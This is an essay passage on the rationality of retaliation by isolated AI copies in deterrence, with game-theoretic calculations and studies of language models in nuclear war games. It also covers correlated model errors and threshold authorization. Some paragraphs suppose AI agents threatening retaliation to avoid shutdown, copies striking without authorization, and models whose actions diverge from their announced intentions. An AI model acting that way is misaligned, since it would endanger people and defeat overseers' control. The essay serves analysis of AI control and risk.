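In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), the philosopher David Gauthier rejected Kavka's split verdict. In MacIntosh's reconstruction of the argument (*Retaliation Rationalized*, 1991), an agent should adopt whichever disposition can be expected to serve its aims best, and then act on it. If a disposition to retaliate is the best one to have before an attack, retaliating is rational when the attack comes, even though it makes things worse from then on. The agent knew that deterrence might fail and accepted that risk when it adopted that disposition.

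The philosopher Mark Vorobej replied to Gauthier that the best disposition changes once an attack has happened. A disposition to retaliate might prevent an attack, but afterwards it can only cause more harm, so an agent that wants the best disposition should then drop it. An agent that foresees dropping it cannot sincerely adopt it. Brams and Kilgour, who applied game theory to superpower conflict, thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if some prior commitment ensured that the retaliator would carry out the threat.

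Gauthier later gave up part of his view. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) proposes a test for a whole policy of making threats. An agent should carry out a failed threat only if doing so still leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the policy. His example is a firm that retaliates when competitors cut their prices. If the policy has gained the firm 50 by discouraging price cuts, and one round of retaliation costs it 20, the firm is still ahead by 30 and should retaliate. What Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat fails the test because carrying it out would bring a disaster larger than everything the policy had gained. He concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat.

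By this standard, copies that protect a firm's network might rationally retaliate against an intruder, but copies that threatened nuclear war could not rationally carry out the threat unless their aims gave little or no weight to the people who would die. A state that wanted copies that would reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons would have to train them to care less about human life, which would make them more dangerous in every other situation.

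David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, took Kavka's side against Gauthier. He saw no contradiction in calling the intention to retaliate right and the retaliation wrong, because forming an intention today and acting on it tomorrow are different acts. But he thought the paradox had nothing to do with real nuclear deterrence. The paradox requires a retaliator who knows that a strike would achieve nothing but vengeance, and nobody could know that in a nuclear war. A president would know that many weapons had exploded, but not how much of the country would survive or how many weapons the enemy had left. A counterattack might destroy those weapons or help to end the war, or it might be useless. Lewis thought that launching one might well be right, and that the crews would be right to obey the order. He also thought that, given the size of the American arsenal, retaliators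 who intended to strike only if it was right would deter an enemy well enough.

Lewis gives a good reason to doubt that a copy would dismiss retaliation as pointless, but his argument is weaker for an isolated copy than for a missile crew. He assumes that a large attack has occurred, and the copy may not know whether one has. He also thinks the crews should obey partly because their orders come from someone who shares their aims, probably knows more, and offers the "only hope of coordinated action". An isolated copy has received no order, so if it strikes, it acts on its own reading of the evidence, without knowing what the other copies are doing.

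### Giving up the choice

The economist Thomas Schelling cared more about how to make an enemy expect retaliation than about whether it would be right. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a weaker position can be an advantage in bargaining. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. A defender who has no choice but to retaliate gains the same advantage.

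Automation is the obvious way to remove the choice of whether to carry out the threat. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites recent survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But it is easier to remove the choice with a tripwire than with an AI copy. A tripwire cannot refuse, though it also cannot recognise a false alarm. An AI copy would be used because it could weigh conflicting evidence, but a copy that can judge whether an alarm is real may also be able to judge whether a strike makes sense. Training might separate these abilities, but it is unclear how reliably.

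Schelling's other idea was the threat that leaves something to chance. A government may be unable to convince an enemy that it would deliberately start a nuclear war, but it can create a situation in which war might break out whether it wants one or not. The chance can be small if the damage would be large. With the earlier figures, a gain of 20 for the attacker and damage of 100, any chance of retaliation above 20 per cent should deter it. If the damage were 10,000, any chance above 1 in 500 should be enough. An attacker might therefore leave a nuclear-armed group of copies alone even if it thought they would almost certainly refuse to fire. This weakens the case for making copies perfectly obedient, because copies that might disobey may still deter an attack. But a force that is partly out of control may also fire when nobody has attacked.

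### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Under causal decision theory, the standard account for many philosophers, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects from now on. Several modern decision theories instead build in something like Gauthier's original view. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent picks the policy that looks best before it knows which situation it is in, and then follows it. A policy specifies what to do in every situation the agent might face. Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that the agent should treat its decision as the output of a procedure that may also be running elsewhere, for instance in its copies or in an enemy's accurate model of it.

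Suppose an attack during a crisis has a 10 per cent chance of happening if the copies would refrain from retaliating, and a 1 per cent chance if they would retaliate. An attack causes a loss of 100, and retaliation adds another 50. A copy that decides after the attack refrains, because the total loss is 100 if it refrains and 150 if it retaliates. A copy that chooses a policy beforehand expects to lose 10 by refraining (10 per cent of 100) and 1.5 by retaliating (1 per cent of 150). It therefore adopts the policy of retaliating, and will carry it out if deterrence fails, even though doing so then increases the loss.

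Copies could follow one policy without communicating if each worked out that the others were running the same procedure and would reach the same answer from the same inputs. Cutting the links between them would not stop them from following that policy, so an attacker would gain less from decapitation.

However, the copies also have to recognise that they are in the same situation. Suppose one copy has lost contact and detected explosions, while another has only lost contact. The policy can cover both cases, but neither copy knows which case the other is in. Even with identical evidence, copies that all reason alike cannot easily divide up the work. If a hundred isolated copies want exactly one of them to respond, they cannot agree on which. Each could respond with a probability of 1 in 100, but then there is a 37 per cent chance that none responds and a 26 per cent chance that two or more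 do. Numbering the copies in advance and giving the job to the first would solve this, unless the attack destroyed that copy.

Copies of a language model may also not behave like the agents in these theories. Developers do not usually program a decision theory into a model. Its behavior depends on its training and on the wording of the problem. Most systems also choose each word partly at random, so two copies with the same weights and inputs can give different answers.

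The main objection is that a commitment also binds copies that have misread the situation. A careful comparison of policies includes such false alarms. Suppose that in the example above, mistaken retaliation causes a loss of 150 because it starts the war. If the chance of such a mistake during the crisis is 1 per cent, the policy of retaliating has an expected loss of 3, still much less than the 10 expected from refraining. Retaliating becomes the worse policy if the chance of a mistake exceeds about 5.7 per cent. If the threat only reduced the chance of an attack from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, that threshold would fall to about 0.33 per cent.

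But the copies would have to estimate these chances beforehand, and the false alarms of the Cold War had causes that nobody had included in an estimate. If the estimate was wrong, a firmly committed copy would strike anyway. Gauthier's 1984 view allowed an agent to abandon its plan in circumstances quite different from those it had envisaged. This exception is sensible, but it leaves an isolated copy to judge whether the circumstances are different enough. An attacker could also exploit it by feeding the copy reasons to reconsider. A copy that never reconsiders makes a more credible threat but is more dangerous in a false alarm.

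### Would missile crews turn their keys?

People have long doubted that officers would go through with a launch. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be an American missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to fire came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him, although he had not refused an order. The episode shows how little private judgement the service was willing to allow. No American crew has received a real wartime order to launch a nuclear missile, so the evidence that crews would obey comes from drills and screening.

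The American system can tolerate some refusals. Five crews share control of each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them. If each crew independently had a 20 per cent chance of refusing, at least two would still turn their keys more than 99 per cent of the time. Five copies of one model might all refuse for the same reason, and if there were a 20 per cent chance of that, the launch would succeed only 80 per cent of the time.

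### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had each of five language models play the leaders of all eight nations in a simulated world. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

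In Payne's own study, published in February 2026, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, to represent an accident or an unauthorized act, and told only that model.

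The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so a single appearance accounts for about 7 percentage points.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
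| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Full strategic war occurred in only three of the 42 appearances. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were GPT-5.2's. In his main text, Payne attributes those two to simulated accidents that pushed less extreme choices up to the maximum, but in some footnotes he describes them as the model's own choice.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that involved at least tactical nuclear use. In the other cases the opponent did not necessarily retaliate, because it could also stay at the same level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

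GPT-5.2's results are the most relevant to refusal. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in only one of six appearances. It once explained that it would not "initiate a nuclear spiral" while conventional responses were available. Its opponents came to expect this restraint and escalated freely, and it lost all four of its open-ended games against other models even though it had more nuclear power than they did. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed.

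The contrast matters for isolated copies because they would also face a deadline if they were about to lose power. A developer who tested such a model only without time pressure might wrongly conclude that it would refuse to strike. The models' stated intentions would not help much either, since across the tournament their actions matched what they had just announced only about 70 per cent of the time.

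Still, these simulations are weak evidence about what a copy would do after a real decapitation. The models played heads of state who could still win, not isolated subordinates whose side had already suffered the blow that retaliation was meant to prevent. They also worked from character descriptions, and one of the two leaders was described as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play may have come from following that description. Nothing real was at stake, and a model that recognises a war game may act differently than it would with real weapons. With real weapons, it might be more cautious than in the games, or might refuse because it was trained not to help kill people. It might also be less cautious if its instructions described the strike as a routine technical task.

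Newer studies have continued this testing, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends it to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

Drills for missile crews have a similar weakness. A crew that turns its keys in an exercise shows that it knows the procedure, and perhaps that it is in the habit of obeying, but not that it would turn them if the crew members' families were dead or dying. The drills do at least use the real equipment and the people who would have to fire, whereas none of the models in Payne's study had the job that the games described.

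### Refusal as a fault and as a safeguard

For someone who relies on the threat, a copy that refuses to carry it out fails on the "always" side of the problem, just as a copy with a broken radio does. A tendency to refuse does the most harm if the enemy knows about it in advance, because a hidden one does not weaken deterrence as long as the enemy expects retaliation.

The least harmful arrangement would therefore be a bluff, in which attackers expect retaliation but the copies would never carry it out. With the numbers used earlier, a successful bluff leaves a 1 per cent chance of an attack and adds no retaliation, so the expected loss is 1. If the enemy sees through it, the chance of an attack returns to 10 per cent and the expected loss to 10. A genuine threat with a 1 per cent chance of mistaken retaliation has an expected loss of 3, so bluffing is better if the chance of exposure is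 below about 22 per cent. Whether a state could keep it that low is doubtful, because the bluff would depend on keeping secret the weights, the test results and everything the developer's staff knew.

Most other people have much more to gain from refusal, including the civilians a retaliatory strike would kill and people in neutral countries who would suffer from the fallout. They benefit from deterrence if it prevents a war. But a copy that refuses because it sees no point in revenge will also refuse in a false alarm, which protects them even if the copy never realises that the alarm is false.

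The best argument for treating refusal as a defect is that a copy that disobeys an order to fire because it disagrees might also disobey an order to hold fire. A state has good reason to worry about this, but it could allow a copy to decline any strike while denying it the means to launch one without a valid order. Similarly, Lewis thought that human officers who would launch whether or not it was right were "a danger to mankind" and should lose their posts.

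If AI agents threatened retaliation to protect themselves from being shut down, the people under threat would have no reason to want the threat to be reliable, and they might be able to make it useless. Gauthier suggests that it may be rational to have a policy of resisting those who make threats. If the agents expected people to shut them down regardless, threatening would gain them nothing, and agents that chose good policies would not do it. But the agents could also commit themselves to retaliating, and each side would want to commit first and let the other find out. If both committed before hearing from the other, people would shut the agents down and the agents would retaliate, which is the outcome both had hoped to avoid.

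## How extra copies raise both reliability and the risk of a rogue act

A coordinator who expects an attack to destroy most copies, or expects some copies to refuse to strike, can run more of them. If any one copy can retaliate by itself, each extra copy makes retaliation after a real attack more likely, but it also adds another that might strike without authorization.

### Sixty copies that can each act alone

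Let p be the chance that a given copy survives an attack and then retaliates. If the copies fail independently of each other, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one retaliates is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Let q be the chance that a given copy strikes without authority in a given year. By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one unauthorized strike that year is

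1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each copy has only a 5 per cent chance of retaliating (p) and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching an unauthorized strike (q). With 60 copies, the chance that none retaliates is 0.95 to the sixtieth power, or about 4.6 per cent, so at least one retaliates about 95 per cent of the time. The annual chance of at least one unauthorized strike is about 5.8 per cent.

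| Copies | At least one retaliates after an attack | At least one unauthorized strike in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 64% | 2.0% |
| 60 | 95% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Reliability rises quickly and then levels off, because an added copy matters only if all the others fail. While the risk of an unauthorized strike is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. Going from 60 to 200 copies adds less than five percentage points to reliability but triples the annual risk.

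The risk also accumulates every year, while reliability matters only if an attack comes. Over ten years, 60 copies have a 45 per cent chance of launching at least one unauthorized strike. If attacks come once a century on average, the force is about six times as likely in any given year to strike without authority as to retaliate after an attack. This comparison leaves out the attacks that the force prevents through deterrence, which is the main reason to have it.

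Protecting each copy better is a safer way to gain reliability than adding copies. If p were 20 per cent instead of 5, 14 copies would give 95 per cent reliability, and the annual risk would be 1.4 per cent. But starting another copy is much cheaper than hardening a data centre, so a coordinator will be tempted to add copies instead.

### Failures with a shared cause

The formulas assume independence, which is rare in practice. Downer opens a paper on redundancy in aviation with a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost power in all four engines over the Indian Ocean on 24 June 1982, after flying into volcanic ash. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which Rausand and Lundteigen define in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* as several failures with one shared cause. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on modeling such failures.

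The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify the problem. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, called beta, comes from causes that make all the components fail together, and that the rest occur independently.

Suppose beta is 10 per cent for the 60 copies. Each copy fails to retaliate 95 per cent of the time, so a shared cause stops all of them 9.5 per cent of the time. Adding copies therefore cannot raise reliability above 90.5 per cent. The next table applies the same beta to unauthorized strikes, so some of those strikes involve all 60 copies at once.

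| Beta | At least one retaliates after an attack | At least one unauthorized strike in a year | All 60 strike without authority in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5.8% | practically never |
| 10% | 88% | 5.3% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 52% | 3.0% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

Shared causes badly damage reliability, but they make incidents of unauthorized strikes rarer. The average number of copies that strike without authority is 0.06 a year in every row. As beta rises, these strikes happen in fewer, larger incidents.

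Whether that is an improvement depends on the weapon. If a single nuclear strike would start a war, one incident in a thousand years is far better than one every 17 years, even if it involves the whole force. With smaller attacks, such as those on computer networks, a government might explain away one rogue copy and compensate the victim. It could hardly do so after 60 simultaneous attacks, because it would look as if the government had ordered them.

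Beta is also unlikely to be the same for failures to retaliate as for wrongful strikes. In this example, most failures to retaliate would come from destroyed machines, and a coordinator can reduce the risk of losing many at once by spreading them over many cities. Refusals and wrongful strikes are more likely to come from the weights or the instructions, which every copy shares wherever it runs.

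The model is crude because it assumes that a cause of failure strikes either one component or all of them. A faulty update might reach only the 20 copies in one data centre, and engineers have more elaborate models for such cases. Still, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta-factor to three AI agents that answer the same request. It does this even when the agents are built on different models, because they usually share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data. The calculation also includes a separate failure rate for the component that combines the agents' answers, and adding agents cannot bring the system's failure rate below that.

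### When every copy has the same flaw

If a genuine order arrives in an unusual format that the model has learned in training to treat as a sign of forgery, all 60 copies may reject it. All 60 may also strike if somebody mistakenly broadcasts an exercise message that the model cannot distinguish from a real attack warning. Comparing the copies with each other would not reveal either error.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, made this argument about autonomous weapons in general. A software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical weapon, so a military should consider the damage they could all do together before anyone corrects the flaw. People also make deadly mistakes, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same one.

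He adds that the damage depends on how soon an operator can intervene. An operator who sees one short-range anti-radar missile hit the wrong target can stop firing. Limiting the damage is harder with the Harpy, a drone that searches for radars for over two and a half hours, because the operator may be unable to recall those already in the air. Isolated copies are a more extreme case, since all of them may make the same mistake before anyone learns of the first.

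Scharre's contrast is a little too favourable to people. In November 1979 the same false data misled officers at several command posts, though they could check it against other sensors.

Language models also differ from the software Scharre had in mind, because the randomness in their output can make identical copies act differently on the same input. This variation is dangerous when any one copy can act alone. Suppose an ambiguous alarm occurs once in 50 years, and each copy that receives it has a 5 per cent chance of striking. Each copy's annual risk is then 1 in 1,000, as before. But when the alarm occurs, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 60 copies strikes.

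A tester who showed the alarm to one copy once would probably see it hold back. To find the problem, the tester would have to repeat the alarm many times and treat even a rare strike as a serious fault.

### Sagan's warning about redundancy

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials moved quickly to add guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. His *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) describes three ways redundancy can backfire: common-mode error, diffusion of responsibility and riskier operation.

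A common-mode error is a fault that makes all the components fail, and an added component can cause one. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of an aircraft on which 40 per cent of engine failures destroy the other engines too, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine had a 10 per cent chance of failing on a flight, far higher than for any real engine, the chance of losing all power would be 10 per cent with one engine, 8.2 per cent with two, 11.5 per cent with three and 15 per cent with four. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

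Sagan's engines are a worse case than the beta-factor model, in which the shared risk stays the same however many components there are. Each added engine brings its own chance of destroying the others. A retaliatory copy could add the same kind of risk. Its wrongful strike might provoke an attack that destroyed the other copies, or an intruder who took it over might find credentials that gave access to the rest.

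A larger guard force is more likely to include a traitor, just as a larger set of copies is more likely to include a rogue one. Bunn (2004) argued in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force can also cope with a traitor more easily. If one of five guards joins three attackers, the defence is in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards makes little difference. This does not hold for copies that can act alone, because a rogue copy does not have to defeat the loyal ones before it strikes. If training caused the disloyalty, every copy may be disloyal.

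Diffusion of responsibility, which Sagan calls social shirking, means that people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the defence succeeds whenever at least one guard does, it works best with two guards, at 84 per cent, and is useless with six. Bunn showed how much this result depends on the assumed loss of effectiveness. If each new guard instead makes the others 5 per cent less effective in relative terms, the defence's effectiveness soon approaches 100 per cent. No public data showed which assumption was closer to the truth.

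This mechanism is the least certain to apply to copies. Sagan noted that engineers can usually ignore it because machine parts are not aware of each other. But a language model whose instructions mention the other copies might hold back because it expects another copy to retaliate, or accept an alarm because it assumes another copy has checked it. A coordinator could reduce this risk by not mentioning the other copies in the instructions, which would be impossible with guards who work side by side. A capable model might still guess that other copies existed.

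AI agents influence each other's judgements when they are in contact. *POIROT* (2026) describes tests in which several agents voted on which of them had caused a failure, first separately and then after reading each other's accounts of their own work. Unanimous votes became more common in all nine combinations of model and task, rising from 0–39 per cent of cases to 30–79 per cent. On one set of tasks the individual votes became more accurate, but the group's verdict did not improve, because the agents were no longer giving independent opinions. This is conformity rather than shirking, and it may help explain why nearly every active agent joined the attack on Hugging Face in 2026. Isolating the agents would prevent conformity, but it would also prevent useful corrections.

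Riskier operation happens when people rely on a backup and take chances they would otherwise avoid. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had two rubber seals (O-rings) in a critical joint of its booster rocket. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that cold would stop the first seal from working. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer had supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals, and the shuttle was destroyed.

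This danger is the same with AI copies, because it comes from how the people in charge behave. A coordinator with 60 copies might keep them on higher alert, test them less or spend less on warning sensors, because losing a few would seem acceptable. Like the managers in 1986, the coordinator would be relying on a backup that could fail under the same conditions as the primary.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force to test Sagan's three claims. Common-mode error was enough to make security fall as managers hired more guards. Shirking wasted effort and made this effect worse. Riskier operation did not make security fall by itself, but it left the system close to the point where a common-mode error could. When security worsened, managers hired even more guards, including more infiltrators than they could screen for. A coordinator who replaced every failed copy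 with several new ones could start a similar cycle, and it would run much faster because new copies need no recruitment. Such a simulation can show that Sagan's claims are consistent with each other, but not how strong the effects are in real life.

### How often language models make the same mistake

The arithmetic so far does not show how much language models actually have in common. Researchers have measured this since 2025, mostly by comparing different models.

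In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

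Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that comes close to testing the act-alone formula. In it, 20 firms ranked the same applicants for a job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the twentieth power). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, which is roughly what five or six independent rankings would produce. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match, so the models' agreement about them was not all error.

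More accurate models could look similar simply because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA to remove this effect. In simplified form, it is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions, and will score zero. If another pair with the same accuracy matched in this way on 91 per cent of questions, they would score 0.5, because they exceed 82 per cent by 9 points out of a possible 18. The full measure also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of each model's confidence.

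Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind anyone would use as a retaliator.

Judging whether an attack has occurred is more like forecasting than like answering exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77 (at 1, errors would rise and fall together perfectly). If the errors are similar in size, the average of three such forecasts is about as accurate as the average of 1.2 independent ones. For human forecasters, the paper cites an earlier range of 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 three people's forecasts are equivalent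 to about 2.1 independent ones. This comparison probably overstates the models' disadvantage, because the human figures come from other research and may involve easier or less surprising events.

Models' failures overlap less on other tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems, and the correlation between any two models' results ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. No two models failed on the same set of problems, so a mixture of them could still catch some mistakes.

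These figures describe different models, and copies of one model should have more in common. As one indication of how much more, Kim and colleagues report that two closely related models from Meta, one apparently built by adding image processing to the other, gave the same answer on 97 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that code written by one model varied less than the code it had learned from, even when the researchers changed the prompt or the amount of randomness. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) warns that agents with the same model and prompt often share systematic errors, which can cancel most of the benefit of combining them.

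Some of the correlation comes from how the operator starts the copies. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether one model's mistakes on different questions tend to occur together. Ali found no detectable pattern when the model drew each answer independently, but did find one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. A coordinator could therefore easily avoid one source of shared error by giving each copy its own seed and examples. This would not help with questions the model itself tends to get wrong, because every copy would still share that tendency.

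Researchers could fairly easily measure directly how often copies of a model make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times and compares each answer with each of another model's. Researchers could compare one model's five answers with each other in the same way. But the result would still come from exam questions, and the shared error rate on a false attack warning could be very different.

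### Mixing different models

Building the force from several models, to keep one flaw from affecting every copy, does not make their failures independent. Software engineers tried this remedy decades ago by having separate teams write the same program. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson which showed that such programs can fail together even when no team copies another's work. Different language models are even less independent, because they learn from much of the same text.

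Suppose that three models share no flaws, which is the best case for mixing them. Each copy has a 1-in-18 chance of surviving an attack, and each model has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to retaliate, in which case all its copies refuse. A force of 60 copies of one model retaliates about 87 per cent of the time. With 20 copies of each model, the figure rises to about 94 per cent, because if one model refuses, the other two can still act.

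Now suppose that each model also has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a flaw that makes all its copies strike without authority. With one model, that is the annual risk of such an incident. With three, the risk is 3 in 10,000, since a flaw in any of them is enough, although each incident involves 20 copies instead of 60. As long as any copy can act alone, diversity therefore makes the force more reliable but also makes wrongful strikes more frequent. Requiring several copies to agree would change this result.

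Different models are also less likely to interpret an instruction in the same way. Eisenhower's officials struggled to define an attack in advance, and three models might define it in three different ways. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 was much more restrained than the other models when there was no deadline, even though all of them played under the same rules. A coordinator would have to test each model's interpretation separately, and the most aggressive one would decide when the force struck first.

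Giving the copies different sources of evidence may be more useful than giving them different weights. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three AI reviewers deciding whether to approve an action, which needed two votes. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3 per cent of the time. Changing only the models reduced this to 96.8 per cent, while giving the reviewers separate evidence reduced it to 6.7 per cent. The simulation's designers programmed the faults, so the figures illustrate the logic and do not measure real models.

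Separate evidence also raised the share of cases in which the reviewers disagreed from 26 to 91 per cent. When reviewers are in contact, disagreement is a useful warning that something is wrong with the evidence. Isolated copies cannot tell that they disagree, so if one has a faulty sensor and the authority to act alone, the others' better evidence will not stop it.

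## Requiring several copies to agree before any can act

To keep one faulty copy from starting a war, a coordinator can take away the copies' power to act alone. Under *threshold authorization*, an action is possible only if at least k of n parties approve it. Nuclear forces have relied on simple versions of this rule since the 1960s, usually together with coded locks.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

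A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. It stops anyone without the code from using the weapon, but knowing the code does not give someone the authority to use it. A thief who learned the code could unlock the weapon, while an officer with a lawful order could not unlock it without the code.

The United States developed these locks largely because it had stationed nuclear weapons with its allies. Around 1960, American inspectors saw German and Turkish aircraft ready for take-off, carrying working American nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in their cockpits. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and Bundy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way.

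The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Kennedy's order of 6 June to fit locks to all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them, and the advice he had received from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably give decisive protection against a mentally disturbed individual and would deter soldiers from using the weapons without permission in a crisis. He thought they could not fully protect a weapon that an organised group had seized unless the weapon destroyed itself when anyone tried to get round the lock. Designers later buried the locks deep inside the weapons and made the weapons disable themselves if anyone tampered with them, but the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) still says only that the locks "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts.

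The Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted the locks, arguing that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. Wiesner replied that the locks were so simple that they would not make the weapons less reliable. He acknowledged that a weapon would not work if its code failed to arrive from a higher headquarters, but he expected the code to get through wherever a launch order could. In an emergency, headquarters could also give the code to the American officer guarding the weapons, which would make them as ready to use, and as dangerous, as they had been without the locks.

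Locks spread slowly outside NATO's European arsenal. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO programme top priority in March. Five months later, the Department of Defense put off a decision about its land-based Minuteman missiles until it had studied a feasibility report (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Blair claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the Minuteman unlock code to eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused permissive action links with other use-control systems. Whatever the lock is called, it cannot restrain crews who all know its code.

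American missile submarines went without such locks for decades because their weapons were hard to steal and a code might not reach the submarines. They relied instead on procedures that involved much of the crew. In 1994, the Pentagon recommended in *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* that all its nuclear systems, including submarines, have coded control devices by 1997.

An isolated copy is like a submarine in that it may never receive a code it needs from the coordinator. Dividing the code among the copies removes their dependence on the coordinator but makes them depend on each other.

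### Two officers and two crews

The two-person rule is a threshold of two. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that at an American land-based missile site, both members of a crew must turn their switches at the same moment to send one launch vote, and a launch takes votes from two crews. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* adds that the switches at Delta One, a former launch centre in South Dakota, were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. The second crew's vote could come from another centre or from an aircraft. A single rogue crew cannot start a launch, and it cannot easily block an authorized one because several other centres can override it.

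A committee of scientists and officials examined the Minuteman launch system before the missiles entered service. The Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) mostly recommended ways to keep the safeguards independent of each other. The committee wanted a system separate from the launch command network to keep each missile disabled until an enabling order arrived. It also wanted two people present whenever anyone handled the codes, and a barrier to stop the two launch officers from seeing each other during a launch, presumably so that neither could signal to or intimidate the other.

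The Department of Defense also separates knowledge from access. It bars people from two-person teams that can reach a weapon if they have "Sigma 14" clearance, which covers information on how someone might defeat a weapon's controls. Copies are harder to separate. If one learned during training how to defeat a control, they all did. A coordinator could keep such information out of the training data and give it only to certain copies, but would have to be sure that the model could not work it out on its own.

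### Two or three out of sixty

The earlier example of 60 copies shows what a threshold costs. Each copy still has a 5 per cent chance of surviving an attack and then retaliating, and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of trying to strike without authority. If the copies behave independently, the chance that exactly i of n copies do something that each does with probability p is

C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i),

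where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of n. There are 60 ways to choose one copy and 1,770 ways to choose two. After an attack, therefore:

- The chance that no copy is able and willing to retaliate is 0.95^60, or 4.6 per cent.
- The chance that exactly one is comes to 60 × 0.05 × 0.95^59, or 14.5 per cent.
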